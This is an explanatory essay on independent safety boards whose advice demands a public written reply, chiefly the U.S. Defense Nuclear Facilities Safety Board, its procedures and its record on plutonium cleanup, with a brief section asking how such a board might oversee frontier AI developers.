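# Independent safety boards whose recommendations require a public reply

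## What a duty to reply is, and how it differs from a veto

A duty to reply is an obligation to answer a recommendation in writing, usually in public and by a deadline. A law may impose this duty, or an organisation may adopt it voluntarily. It lets an independent board demand an explanation from a more powerful body without controlling what that body does. The United States has used this arrangement at its nuclear weapons sites since 1988, when Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, or "the Board") to advise the Secretary of Energy.

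In January 2024, for example, the Board made a recommendation about the transport of radioactive material within Los Alamos National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in New Mexico. According to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, the Board had found that the laboratory was not analysing some possible accidents, such as a vehicle crashing off a steep cliff, and lacked adequate safety controls. It recommended that the Energy Department strengthen its rules for such transport and correct the laboratory's safety document. The Board could not halt the shipments or fine anyone. The Secretary of Energy could accept or reject the advice, but under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Board recommendations* (2023), had to do so in writing and publish the answer.

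In the advise-and-respond model, a board makes a recommendation, and the agency or company that receives it (the addressee) must reply but still decides whether to follow it.

### Three degrees of power

Under a duty to reply, an addressee that disagrees with a board's recommendation must say so publicly, but can then carry on. Without that duty, the addressee can ignore the advice without breaking any rule. A board with a veto can stop an activity, or prevent it from starting, by withholding approval. For example, an American commercial reactor cannot operate without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however good the operator's arguments are.

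The middle degree is harder to assess than the other two because its force comes largely from outside the board. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A duty to reply secures the explanation but not the consequences, and for Bovens the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely supplying information. Those consequences can come from outside the forum. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against government, often have no formal sanctions but can still be very effective, partly because a parliament can put pressure on the minister concerned. A safety board without a veto is in much the same position, since it needs somebody else to care about the reply.

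### How an answer could change conduct

Somebody has to sign the reply, and a person who expects to give reasons may think harder before acting. Psychological evidence supports this, but only under some conditions. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. They promised some participants anonymity and told the others to expect a recorded conversation in which they would justify their opinions. Some of the second group knew whether their listener was liberal or conservative, while others knew nothing about the listener. The researchers also varied whether people wrote down their thoughts before or after committing to a position.

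Participants who knew the listener's views shifted their own towards them. Those who did not know the listener's views and had not yet taken a stand thought in a more complex and self-critical way. Once people had committed themselves, they spent most of their effort justifying what they had said. Tetlock and his co-authors also describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), in which decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board of directors.

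An Energy Secretary who answers the Board meets neither of the conditions for self-criticism, because the recommendation announces the Board's view and the department has often followed the criticised practice for years. On these findings, one would expect the Secretary either to agree readily or to send a well-drafted defence. Self-criticism is more likely from a site manager who has yet to settle a design and knows that the Board may ask about it, but not what it will ask. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that the useful kind comes before the decision and involves a respected audience whose views are unknown. However, writing about capital punishment for a few minutes is quite different from running a government department, where lawyers and several layers of staff draft the reply.

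Legislators can also use the written reply to oversee the agency. Political scientists use the term "fire alarms" for oversight in which outsiders watch an agency and alert Congress when something goes wrong, so that members don't have to watch it themselves. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that such mechanisms sometimes work only if individual legislators step in, and that scholars know far less about legislators' decisions to do so than about the mechanisms. A published refusal therefore relies on a member of Congress having the time to read it and a reason to pursue it.

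Courts can use the record too, but how specific a reply they require depends on how clear the advice was. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to explain any important departure from the advice of its scientific committee on air quality. A panel of twenty-three scientists unanimously recommended a health standard for ozone between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million, but in 2008 EPA chose 0.075, citing uncertain evidence at lower levels. States and health groups sued. In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit confirmed that the advice did not bind EPA but that EPA had to answer a scientific finding with a scientific reason. The court upheld the standard because the committee had never made clear whether its ceiling of 0.070 rested on a finding that people would suffer harm at that level or on a judgement about how much protection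 was enough. If the committee had made the scientific finding, EPA's general appeal to uncertainty would have failed.

British judges have made a similar distinction. In the Bradley case of 2008, which Endicott summarises in *Chapter 13 notes on key cases*, the Court of Appeal held that a minister may reject the Parliamentary Ombudsman's conclusions but must defend in Parliament any refusal of the recommended remedy. But it quashed the minister's response because no reasonable minister could have disagreed with one of the findings. In *Equitable Members Action Group v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2009), the judges required "cogent" reasons for rejecting an ombudsman's findings, meaning more than a preference for the government's own view. They did not apply that test directly to the recommended compensation scheme. Courts might therefore give a safety board more help when it reports that a crane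 can fail than when it recommends buying a new one. They can help only if the law makes the duty enforceable and someone has the right and the money to sue.

Refusing a recommendation may also damage the addressee's reputation. Bovens counts having to explain oneself in front of television cameras as a consequence in itself. This assumes that an audience exists, that it can follow the technical dispute, and that the addressee cares what it thinks. Secrecy weakens the pressure, and the publication rules for the Board's recommendations exempt classified information. If refusing in public is embarrassing and accepting is not, a sensible official will accept and then do very little. Publicity puts most of its pressure on the reply and much less on the years of work that follow.

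Finally, a recommendation can put a neglected hazard on a busy official's agenda, and the duty to reply sets a deadline for considering it. This could catch the accident on the cliff road at Los Alamos, for example, which the laboratory had not analysed. A recommendation helps in this way only if managers have neglected the hazard. If they have studied it and decided to accept it, they learn nothing new from a letter. The board also needs the expertise and access to notice what managers missed, and enough restraint not to distract the Secretary from large problems with small ones.

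### Who should have the last word

The usual argument for leaving the decision with the addressee is that responsibility for safety should not be split. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, holds that prime responsibility must rest with the person or organisation responsible for the activity. If an outside body approves each step, operators can start to treat approval as the goal and blame the approver when something breaks. DNFSB (1998), a report ordered by Congress, endorsed the choice to keep responsibility with the Energy Secretary and make the Board an adviser, and warned that regulation commonly brings delay. The DNFSB letter of November 1998 that accompanied the report added that external regulation would harm national security and raise operating costs. The Board knew the subject well, but it was discussing its own future and so had an interest in the outcome.

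An adviser can also afford to be candid. A regulator that shuts a plant must expect a lawsuit and will want proof first. A board whose words stop nothing can raise a worry while the evidence is still incomplete, and can be wrong now and then without having closed a factory by mistake. This seems to me^

The objection to a duty to reply is that it doesn't force the recipient to stop the process in question, either while it drafts its reply or afterwards if it rejects the recommendation.

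Publishing a reason does not prevent an accident in the meantime. The institution whose judgement prompted the oversight also keeps the final decision. According to GAO, the Board originated at a time when the urgency of maintaining the nuclear deterrent had put production ahead of safety, and officials and lawmakers doubted that the Energy Department could keep its sites safe without outside scrutiny. Congress responded by giving the Board an advisory role and leaving the department in charge.

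### Four tests of discipline

To say that a board "disciplines" an addressee could mean several things, and it is easy to slide from a weak meaning to a strong one. Four tests keep them apart:

1. **A reply on time.** The addressee answers in writing by the deadline.
2. **Acceptance.** The addressee agrees to the recommendation, in whole or in an identifiable part.
3. **Completion.** The addressee carries out the actions that it promised.
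4. **A changed outcome.** The hazard is smaller, or the decision different, than it would have been without the recommendation.

An addressee can pass the first three and fail the last. In an invented example, a laboratory keeps 400 drums of flammable radioactive waste in a building whose sprinkler pipes might break in an earthquake. A board recommends that the responsible department assess the pipes and improve its readiness for a fire. The department replies a week early and accepts the recommendation in full. It promises an engineering study, a new emergency procedure and a training course, and delivers them all within a year. The study finds that the pipes would break in an earthquake. But the department has no money for new pipes and nowhere else to put the drums, so the drums stay where they are, and the fire crew's new procedure relies on water that the broken pipes could not deliver.

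The department carried out the activity the board asked for, and nobody lied or missed a deadline. If the board had instead asked for braced pipes or an empty building by a fixed date, completing the work would have reduced the hazard, but the department would also have had more reason to refuse.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, review how to hold intelligence analysts to account and describe problems with two approaches. Judging people by their procedures can decay into ritual, with a show of rigour that deflects awkward questions. If they are judged by results, a warning that people heed can look mistaken afterwards. Safety boards constantly face this second problem, because serious nuclear accidents are rare and a quiet decade proves little about a board's advice. The practical course is to look for changes in the hazard itself, such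 as stronger pipes, fewer drums or an abandoned design, and to ask whether they would have come anyway. An official may also reject a recommendation in public and quietly fix the problem, so a public rejection doesn't show that the advice had no effect.

### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop these models and must judge whether each new one is safe enough to release or use internally. A government could appoint a regulator to supervise those judgements, with or without a veto over release. Either the developer or the regulator might rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might claim that its model gives a novice no serious help in making a biological weapon, and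 support the claim with test results and a description of the model's safeguards. An independent board could examine the safety case, identify its weaknesses and require a public reply.

The effect of a duty to reply depends heavily on who must reply. A developer would be replying about a product it wants to sell, and might not have to explain itself to any legislature. A regulator's position would be closer to that of the Energy Secretary or EPA, with lawmakers and perhaps judges reading its reasons. If the regulator held a veto of its own, it could turn the board's advice into an order. It is unclear whether such a board would discipline frontier AI developers, their regulators, both or neither.

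<!-- Editor: in "Who should have the last word", delete the stray fragment "This seems to me^" at the end of the second paragraph. -->

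## How the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations work

The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons sites and also makes the nuclear safety rules for them. Its predecessors had combined the two jobs since the Second World War, with no independent overseer in the executive branch. In the Board's founding law, reprinted as amended in DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023), Congress describes the Secretary of Energy as "operator and regulator" of the sites.

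### Why Congress chose an adviser

Offenhauer's *The First Twenty Years* (2009), a history that the Library of Congress prepared under an agreement with the Board, describes the evidence that Congress heard in the years around the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Between 1979 and 1986, four reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina had run at power levels well above what their emergency cooling could handle in an accident. A uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, had leaked more than 230 tons of radioactive material into a river valley over three decades. Witnesses also described good advice that the government had ignored. In the late 1950s, an expert committee had called a containment dome "essential" for a reactor in Washington state, but the government built the reactor without one. For 21 years, officials hid a 1966 report that urged major safety reforms.

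After that history, several members of Congress wanted something stronger than another advisory committee. One House bill would have put the weapons sites under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission did not want them because it was short of resources, had no experience of weapons production, and preferred to keep civilian and military atomic energy separate. Representative Norman Dicks proposed a new agency under a single administrator, who could limit radioactive emissions and suspend operations or construction if the administrator found that the public lacked reasonable protection. Senator John Glenn's milder bill proposed a board of three experts who could only advise, but critics thought it would stop the Secretary from rejecting advice on preventing accidents without the President's agreement.

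The department and its supporters on the Senate Armed Services Committee feared that safety rules would halt weapons production. Warheads need tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays with a half-life of about 12 years, and the ageing Savannah River reactors were the country's only source of it. They argued that losing the reactors would amount to unilateral disarmament. The committee also worried that a board with a vague mandate would pursue small hazards at great expense, and that groups hostile to nuclear weapons would sue to make it do so. It therefore asked for "adequate protection" of the public, the standard already used for commercial reactors, and required the Board to consider whether its advice was technically and economically feasible.

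The disagreement that mattered most for the final design was about publicity. Joseph Salgado, the department's Under Secretary, argued that public scrutiny would be enough to make a Secretary take the Board seriously. On this view, earlier committees had failed because the department could ignore them without consequence, and a fixed procedure for replying in public would end that. Glenn was less confident because much of what the Board and the department had to discuss was classified, so the public would never see it. He wanted the President to settle serious disputes instead.

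Congress mostly sided with Salgado, keeping presidential decisions only for imminent or severe threats. It also told the Board to report after five years on whether it needed stronger powers, partly to reassure Glenn, who called the legislation a scaled-down version of the original proposal. President Reagan signed the law on 29 September 1988.

The Board answered that it did not. Others continued to press for outside regulation, as DNFSB's *Report to Congress on the Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998) recounts. In December 1995, a committee appointed by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary recommended that either the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a restructured Board regulate the department's nuclear sites. The Commission had changed its mind and voted in 1997 to support taking on the work. A departmental working group estimated that full regulation by the Commission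 would cost $150–200 million a year, while sharing the job with the Board would cost $50–60 million. Congress kept the Board in its advisory role.

### Members and quorum

The President appoints the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. They must be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety, and they cannot have significant financial ties to the Department of Energy or its contractors. No more than three can belong to the same political party. Terms last five years. Members can serve a second term only if they joined more than two years into their first, so anyone who joins at the start of a term must leave when it ends. The chair runs the staff, but every member has one vote. The law caps the staff at the equivalent of 130 full-time employees, and GAO counted about 110 in 2025.

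The Board needs a quorum of three members in office to act formally, though fewer can hold hearings. If vacancies or illness take it below three, the chair can exercise the Board's powers for up to a year in consultation with another member. To make a recommendation in that period, the chair must first notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days. Another member must also agree, so a lone member cannot make recommendations.

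Congress also tried to keep the Board's seats full by requiring the President to explain delays in nominating members. Within 180 days of a term's end, the President must either nominate someone or send the Senate Armed Services Committee an explanation and a plan for making a nomination. The President must then report again every 90 days until there is a nomination. The Board still lost its quorum on 31 January 2025, as the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* describes.

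### From draft to decision

A Board recommendation is usually a set of related requests under a single title, so the Secretary can accept some parts and reject others. By November 1998 the Board had issued 38 sets containing 174 specific recommendations.

The procedure in the U.S. Code begins in private. At least 30 days before making a recommendation, the Board must send the Secretary a draft with its findings, data and analysis. The Secretary has 30 days to comment, and the Board can allow longer. Congress added this stage in January 2013. It lets the department correct mistakes and, perhaps more usefully, think about the problem before taking a public position. Tetlock and his co-authors found that people were most open to criticism at that point. Officials can also use this stage to negotiate for a weaker recommendation. When the Board issues the final version, it must publish the Secretary's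 related correspondence alongside it, so outsiders can see what the department objected to. If the Board drops the recommendation, the procedure does not require anyone to publish the draft.

The Board publishes the final recommendation in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, and gives the public 30 days to comment. It passes the comments to the Secretary, who must reply within 45 days of publication. The department therefore has about two weeks to consider comments that arrive on the last day, unless the Board extends the deadline, which it can do by up to 45 days.

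The Secretary of Energy's reply must accept or reject each part of the recommendation, describe the actions that will follow, and give the Secretary's views on the advice. The Secretary also publishes the reply and invites comments on it, and the Board can hold a hearing. Classified information is exempt at every stage, so Glenn's worry about secrecy still applies.

The Secretary writes little of the department's reply. DOE's *Interface Manual*, in a version written before Congress added the draft stage, assigns the work to a manager senior enough to get commitments from the offices involved. A response team considers the causes of the problem, the public comments, the costs and the effect on other programmes, and asks Board members what they want. The manual warns staff not to write only that the Secretary accepts a recommendation, because the Board will take that as agreement to its own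 interpretation and will object if the department later retreats. Officials therefore have a reason to write narrower acceptances that state in their own words what they are agreeing to.

The manual says officials should brief at least one Board member on their concerns before formally rejecting a recommendation. It also says they can expect the Board to tolerate a partial rejection if the department gives sound reasons and proposes another way to protect people. The statute is stricter, requiring the Board to reaffirm or revise its original recommendation if the Secretary rejects any part of it, though the Board could presumably adopt the department's alternative in a revision.

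If the Board reaffirms or revises its recommendation, the Secretary has 30 days after hearing from the Board to make a final decision on whether to carry out all or part of it. The Secretary publishes the decision with its reasoning and sends a written report to six congressional committees, three in each chamber. Outright acceptance requires no such report, so Congress made refusal more work and more visible. The Secretary can still refuse, and the procedure gives the Board no further step after that.

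### From acceptance to finished work

The department must prepare an implementation plan for whatever the Secretary accepts. The plan is due within 90 days of the date the Secretary's final decision is published. For an uncontested recommendation, the acceptance is the final decision. The Secretary can take 45 more days by sending the Board and the six committees an explanation. Unlike the extension for the first reply, this one does not need the Board's consent. Officials can start the work before they finish the plan.

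The department has one year from sending the plan to carry it out. If the work will take longer, the Secretary must tell the committees why and when it will be finished. The law sets no further deadline and no penalty for missing the one-year deadline.

The table below counts days from when the Board sends its draft. It assumes that each side uses its full time without an extension, and that the Board publishes its recommendation at once and reaffirms it on the day of a rejection. In the contested case, the Secretary finally accepts at least part of the recommendation.

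| Step | Time allowed | Day reached if the Secretary accepts | Day reached if the Secretary first rejects |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Board sends the draft | No deadline | 0 | 0 |
| Secretary comments and Board publishes the recommendation | 30 days for comments | 30 | 30 |
| Secretary accepts or rejects | 45 days | 75 | 75 |
| Secretary makes a final decision after reaffirmation | 30 days | Not needed | 105 |
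| Secretary sends the implementation plan | 90 days | 165 | 195 |
| Department completes the work | One year | 530 | 560 |

If the Board sent a draft on 1 January, the plan would arrive in mid-June, or in mid-July after a dispute. The two 45-day extensions would move those dates to mid-September and mid-October. Before 2013 there was no draft stage, so the process was 30 days shorter in each case.

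These figures exclude the time the Board spends deliberating, which the law does not limit. Its staff may study a hazard for months or years before anyone drafts a recommendation. Members can also take as long as they like to consider the Secretary's comments, or to decide whether to reaffirm or revise a recommendation. The deadlines therefore put far more pressure on the department than on the Board, though workers near the hazard have to wait for both.

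The 90-day limit does not guarantee a good plan. In its early years, the Board sent back several plans that its members considered too vague. The worst case, according to Offenhauer, was the Board's second recommendation, made in 1990, on the department's safety standards. The department submitted five versions of its plan over 51 months before the Board was satisfied. The statute does not expressly give the Board power to approve plans, so the Board's leverage came from its willingness to say publicly that a plan was inadequate and from the department's desire to close the matter.

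The Secretary can also accept a recommendation and then report that the department cannot carry it out. The Secretary can do this when budget constraints make the work impracticable, or when the work would affect the department's ability to meet the year's requirements for the nuclear weapons stockpile. The Secretary must send the recommendation and this finding to the President and the six committees. When Congress passed the law, the negotiators from the two chambers explained that the President could then check whether the department had balanced money, materials and safety properly. But the law does not require the President to answer or Congress to provide the money.

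A department that could not afford the new sprinkler pipes it needed would use this exception. The exception still has some value, because the Secretary must report the shortage in writing to the appropriations committees, which could fund the repair. But it covers the two most likely reasons for leaving an expensive hazard in place, and Congress did not define how large a cost makes a repair "impracticable".

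### Imminent or severe threats

The process is much shorter if the Board decides that a recommendation concerns an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety. It skips the draft, the 45-day reply and the reaffirmation. The Board sends the recommendation to the Energy Secretary and the President at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Energy Secretary advises the President, who decides whether to accept it. The Board must promptly publish the recommendation, except for classified information, and send it to the congressional committees. The President must promptly notify the same committees of the decision and the reasons for it.

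The Senate committee that shaped the law gave the overpowered Savannah River reactors as an example of when the Board might use this route. It gave Glenn what the original bill had sought for a wider class of disputes, by taking the last word away from the official who runs the sites. But the law sets no deadline for the President's decision and does not suspend the dangerous activity in the meantime, so a reactor running too hot stays that way unless the department turns it down or the President orders it to.

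### Powers behind the advice

The Board decides what to investigate, and it has much more power to obtain information than to change what the department does. The Secretary must give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the sites, people and information that it considers necessary. In 2019 Congress replaced "ready access" with that wording and added that the duty applies whatever hazard category the Secretary assigns to a building. The private contractors that operate the sites must cooperate only as far as their contracts provide or they agree, so their cooperation depends partly on how the department drafts those contracts.

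The Secretary can withhold information from someone who lacks a security clearance or does not need it for their work. If the Board requested the information in writing, the Secretary must put any refusal in writing. Twice a year, the Board and the Secretary each send the congressional defence committees a list of these refusals, and the Secretary must include reasons. The Board cannot publish information that the law protects, including records of the department's internal deliberations, so it may be unable to tell the public everything it knows about a disputed decision.

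Board members can also subpoena witnesses and documents. If someone disobeys, the Board can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further disobedience as contempt. Offenhauer found that the Board had not used its subpoena power in its first two decades. The power may still have encouraged people to cooperate, but it is impossible to tell how much from the history.

Much of the Board's everyday knowledge comes from staff who work at the sites. GAO found that the Board had resident inspectors and other technical staff at five of the department's ten active defence nuclear sites in 2025. The Board publishes weekly reports by the inspectors and monthly reports by headquarters engineers on the other five sites. The Board has no authority over naval reactors or the safety of the weapons themselves, but it can see information about weapons that it needs to judge the safety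 of a building or process.

The only orders the Board can give are reporting requirements, which are demands for information that bind the Secretary. These have gradually displaced formal recommendations. Before 1995 the Board issued 31 recommendations and 17 letters with reporting requirements, but from 1995 to 2002 it issued 14 recommendations and 72 such letters. In fiscal 2024 it sent 20 letters identifying safety issues, ten of which included a reporting requirement.

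One of these letters concerned a planned plutonium plant at Savannah River. Its designers had assumed that workers would see, hear or smell a spill or fire and leave before receiving any radiation dose. Designs for the department's other plutonium plants did not rely on that assumption. The Board asked for a written report and a briefing. A letter like this can reach engineers while they are still designing a plant, without the months of public procedure that a recommendation involves. The Board judged that reporting requirements brought faster replies, and that recommendations worked best for broad problems affecting many sites.

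The drawback is that the Secretary only has to provide information, not accept or reject anything, publish reasons or prepare a plan. Conversation is even easier. The Board's staff regularly discuss problems with officials and contractors, who may fix them immediately. The Board has praised this as an efficient way to improve safety, while some observers objected that the public might never learn about the problem. These informal fixes also make the Board's influence hard to measure. Congress has asked the Board to assess its own effect by reporting every year on the safety improvements that resulted from its work.

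### Construction and the courts

The Board must review the design of every new defence nuclear facility before construction starts and monitor the work afterwards. But neither an action of the Board nor its failure to act may "delay or prevent the Secretary of Energy from carrying out the construction". If its members think a foundation is too weak, they have to convince the Secretary to change it before it is built.

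The law also gives little help to anyone trying to enforce a recommendation in court. Its judicial review clause applies the general rules for challenging federal agencies to "the activities of the Board", so someone harmed by the Board's conduct can ask a judge to decide whether it acted lawfully. The clause does not let the Board sue the Secretary of Energy, and does not mention the Secretary's decisions. A neighbour of a weapons site who objected to the Secretary rejecting a recommendation would have to sue the department under the general law, prove a concrete injury, and persuade the court that judges can review a refusal to take optional advice. Even a neighbour who won would probably get only a better explanation, because Congress left the choice to the Secretary.

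Two early lawsuits were about the Board's secrecy. According to Judge Randolph's 1990 opinion for the D.C. Circuit, the Board at first maintained that it was not an "agency" under the federal open-records and open-meetings laws. Two organisations challenged this and won. The court held that the Board was more than an adviser because, in words that Offenhauer quotes, it "forces public decisions about health and safety". In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1992), however, the same court allowed the Board to close the meetings at which it deliberates on its recommendations, although the public can still read the recommendations and the Secretary's replies.

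## What accepted recommendations changed at nuclear weapons sites

Energy Secretaries accepted every recommendation that DNFSB made in its first twenty years. DNFSB told Congress in November 1998 that no Secretary had rejected one, and Offenhauer found in September 2009 that this was still true and that each recommendation had an implementation plan. Refusals came only later, and the problems in those first two decades arose from what the department did after it accepted a recommendation.

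### The record in numbers

The Board has issued at least 62 recommendations since 1990. This total combines the 45 it made up to 2002 with the later ones named in two Department of Energy lists, *Recommendation Commitments Performance Report by Recommendation* (2013) and the undated *Recommendation Documents*. The total may be one or two too low.

| Period | Recommendations | Average per year |
|---|---:|---:|
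| 1990–1994 | 31 | 6.2 |
| 1995–2002 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 2003–2015 | At least 13 | 1.0 |
| 2016–2025 | 4 | 0.4 |

The most recent recommendation dates from January 2024. The fall in the number of recommendations has several possible causes, and the numbers alone are not enough to tell them apart. Reporting requirements took the place of some recommendations, and the Department of Energy dealt with many of the worst hazards of the early 1990s. The Board issued no recommendations between 2016 and 2018, when its members were badly divided, according to assessments that GAO reviewed. It lost its quorum in January 2025, which made it harder to issue new ones.

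Most of the 62 are now closed, meaning the Board no longer tracks them as recommendations. In its May 2026 annual report to Congress, the Department of Energy (2026) listed two accepted recommendations whose plans were unfinished at the end of September 2025. One was the Los Alamos transport recommendation. The other, from 2020, concerned the department's nuclear safety rules, and officials had completed 11 of its 17 milestones before October 2024. The department's undated list also marks a 2019 recommendation on tritium facilities at Savannah River as open, though the 2026 report gives no plan for it. That would leave about 59 closed.

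The Board closes a recommendation when it judges that it no longer needs to pursue it, which is sometimes before the work is complete. In 2014, it closed a ten-year-old recommendation although it had not fully verified one part of the department's plan (Exchange Monitor, 2014). The department's tracking table for February 2013 shows that officials had made 422 commitments under 13 recommendations and completed 294 of them, or 70 per cent, while 25 were overdue. The table leaves out recommendations that the Board had already closed, so it understates how much the department finished overall. Even so, the department told Congress in 2026 that an implementation plan usually takes longer than the year the law allows.

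The department can also complete a plan by producing documents. In a 2009 recommendation, the Board asked the department for a policy on using numerical risk estimates in nuclear safety, Fletcher reported in the trade press. Officials set up a working group, revised the safety policy, wrote a technical standard and developed a training course. These steps met the Board's request, but they don't show whether any building became safer.

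### Plutonium left in the production line

The clearest evidence about physical hazards comes from Recommendation 94-1, which the Board made in May 1994. When the department stopped producing weapons material in the late 1980s, it expected to start again soon. Workers left plutonium in tanks, pipes, plastic bottles and cans not designed for long storage. Spent reactor fuel, normally kept under water only briefly before chemical processing, stayed in its pools and corroded.

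DNFSB's *Recommendation 94-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (1994) warned that imminent hazards could arise within two to three years. At Savannah River, old tanks held tens of thousands of gallons of solutions containing plutonium and other highly radioactive elements. The Board expected that if an earthquake broke the tanks, the building would become practically impossible to clean. A pool at Hanford, in Washington state, held hundreds of tons of corroding fuel near the Columbia River and had already leaked several times. At Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado, some plutonium was probably touching plastic, and that contact can produce hydrogen and compounds that catch fire in air.

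At a 1995 public meeting that Offenhauer quotes, Davis Hurt, an engineer on the Board's staff, described the daily risks. A drum of plutonium waste had recently exploded and contaminated two workers. An operator had also drained plutonium solution into bottles and stood them side by side. If the line had held a little more solution, the bottles could have started a nuclear chain reaction, which Hurt thought would probably be fatal in such a plant. He recalled that the department had not at first agreed that all these problems were severe or urgent.

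In its recommendation "Improved Schedule for Remediation", the Board asked for a plan to put the most worrying materials into safe temporary storage within two to three years. It suggested about eight years for bringing all stored plutonium metal and oxide up to a new standard. Secretary O'Leary replied on 31 August 1994, a day before the deadline in the Board's timeline. Her letter (Department of Energy, 1994) accepted the recommendation on the understanding that the department might not finish within those periods. This counts as an acceptance in every tally, even though O'Leary declined to promise the schedule for which the recommendation was named.

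### Six years of slipping dates

The implementation plan of February 1995 did set dates. By January 2000 the department had missed so many that the Board issued a second recommendation, 2000-1, on the same materials. In it, DNFSB (2000) compared the original dates with the latest estimates:

| Material | First promised date | Estimate in January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 230,000 litres of highly enriched uranium solution, Savannah River | December 1997 | December 2003, which the Board did not find credible |
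| More than 300 kg of plutonium in solution, Hanford | January 1999 | December 2001 |
| 14,400 litres of americium and curium solution, Savannah River | November 1999 | November 2004 at the earliest |
| 2,100 tonnes of spent fuel, Hanford | December 1999 | December 2003, and August 2005 for the sludge |
| 700 kg of plutonium metal and alloys, Hanford | May 2002 | March 2001 |
| 800 kg of plutonium oxide, Savannah River | May 2002 | No date |
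| More than a tonne of plutonium in residues, Los Alamos | May 2002 | September 2005 |

The Board mainly chose materials that were well behind schedule, so the table makes the whole programme look worse than it was. In the same document, the Board credited the department with easing most of the immediate dangers. Savannah River had turned about 300,000 litres of plutonium solution into metal and sealed it in about 80 welded steel cans. Rocky Flats had treated almost all of its plutonium solutions and vented many drums to stop gas building up. Most sites had repackaged the plutonium that was in contact with plastic.

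Officials usually blamed the delays on a lack of money. The Board wrote that it did not understand why the department had not reported the shortfall to the President and Congress, as the law required. The Board had no stronger way to enforce that requirement than a recommendation, so in Recommendation 2000-1 it asked the Secretary to estimate the shortfall and send the notice.

Money was only part of the explanation. Engineers had trouble with the melter meant to turn the americium and curium into glass, and work on the Hanford pools stalled after a change of contractors. The Board blamed poor management for repeated failures at Hanford's plutonium plant. It now asked the department to rank the remaining jobs by danger and start with the liquids, because they could spread most easily and the liquid uranium could set off a chain reaction.

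### A can that failed

Los Alamos was the slowest site. In 1998 the department promised to make its surplus plutonium there safe by fiscal 2005, but in January 2001 it moved the date to 2010. The Board objected by letter in March 2001, November 2001 and August 2002 (DNFSB 2004). In two of those letters, it specifically warned about leaving old residues in their packaging, which included cans with slip-on lids. On 29 July 2003 the department's local office approved a plan that kept the late dates. A week later, a slip-lid can of rags contaminated with plutonium-238 leaked, and two workers took radioactive material into their bodies.

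The Board had been right about that type of can. The approved plan did not include the rags, so faster work under it would not have removed this one. Since 1996 the laboratory had put about 155 containers of the rags on the floor of one room. It had treated 12 in two years, although each took only a few days. The laboratory then agreed to repackage the rest but did not speed up its wider programme. The Board demanded a revised plan within 120 days.

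The Board closed Recommendation 94-1 in April 2008. Eggenberger (2008), its chairman, wrote that the department had dealt with the most urgent risks and that the Board would follow the six remaining milestones under Recommendation 2000-1. In December 2013 Winokur (2013), a later chairman, closed 2000-1 with 47 of 50 commitments complete. The unfinished work included sludge from the Hanford pools and a little material at Los Alamos. In a letter, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2013), the part of the department responsible for weapons, described the Los Alamos material as about 20 kilograms of depleted uranium and 5 kilograms of other heavy radioactive elements, none of it plutonium.

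On the four tests, the department replied on time and accepted the recommendation with a condition. It completed most of the work nearly twenty years after the recommendation, although the Board had asked for the urgent part within two or three years. The hazard shrank because plutonium metal in a welded can is much harder to spill than plutonium dissolved in an old tank.

How much of that the Board caused is less certain. Offenhauer credits its pressure with prompting the project to empty the Hanford pools, but wrote the history under an agreement with the Board. In its 1994 recommendation, the Board acknowledged that Idaho had begun moving fuel out of one bad pool and that the department had drafted a storage standard. Some of the cleanup would have happened anyway. Given how relaxed some officials had been about the most dangerous jobs, the Board probably sped those up and had less influence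 over the lengthy work that followed.

### Would a regulator have done better?

In its fifth annual report, in 1995, the Board wrote that getting the Secretary to accept recommendations had been easy and that the problem was "subsequent inaction". The Board's critics concluded that the department needed a regulator with the power to enforce its decisions. A House bill of 1994 would have required Nuclear Regulatory Commission licences for new weapons plants, and another in 2000 would have abolished the Board and moved its staff to the Commission.

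O'Leary's advisory committee made the fullest case for regulation in December 1995. It argued that the department had a conflict of interest because it ran the weapons programme and judged its own safety, and that this conflict caused many of its safety problems. The committee also argued that the public would not trust such a body's safety claims, particularly after decades of secrecy. It thought the Board was too small to fill the gap and lacked enforcement powers. Representative Daniel Schaefer argued in 1998 that managers would run the sites more safely if they knew that a watchdog with full enforcement authority was monitoring them.

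The Board replied that its critics exaggerated the department's freedom. Federal and state environmental agencies already regulated much of the department's waste and pollution, and the department could itself shut down a contractor's work. The Board thought the real problem was that the department had too few chemists and engineers to stabilise waste and dismantle weapons. Licensing would add hearings and lawsuits without supplying more of these specialists. The Board also cost about $17 million a year, while the Commission was estimated to need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff.

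The Senate Armed Services Committee, which had shaped the Board's founding law, agreed with the Board. O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, tested the alternative in a pilot project that simulated regulation by the Commission at a few sites. Congress's auditors pointed out in 1998 that those sites had no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated buildings, so the pilot did not cover the places that had caused the dispute. By 2000 the campaign for a regulator had faded.

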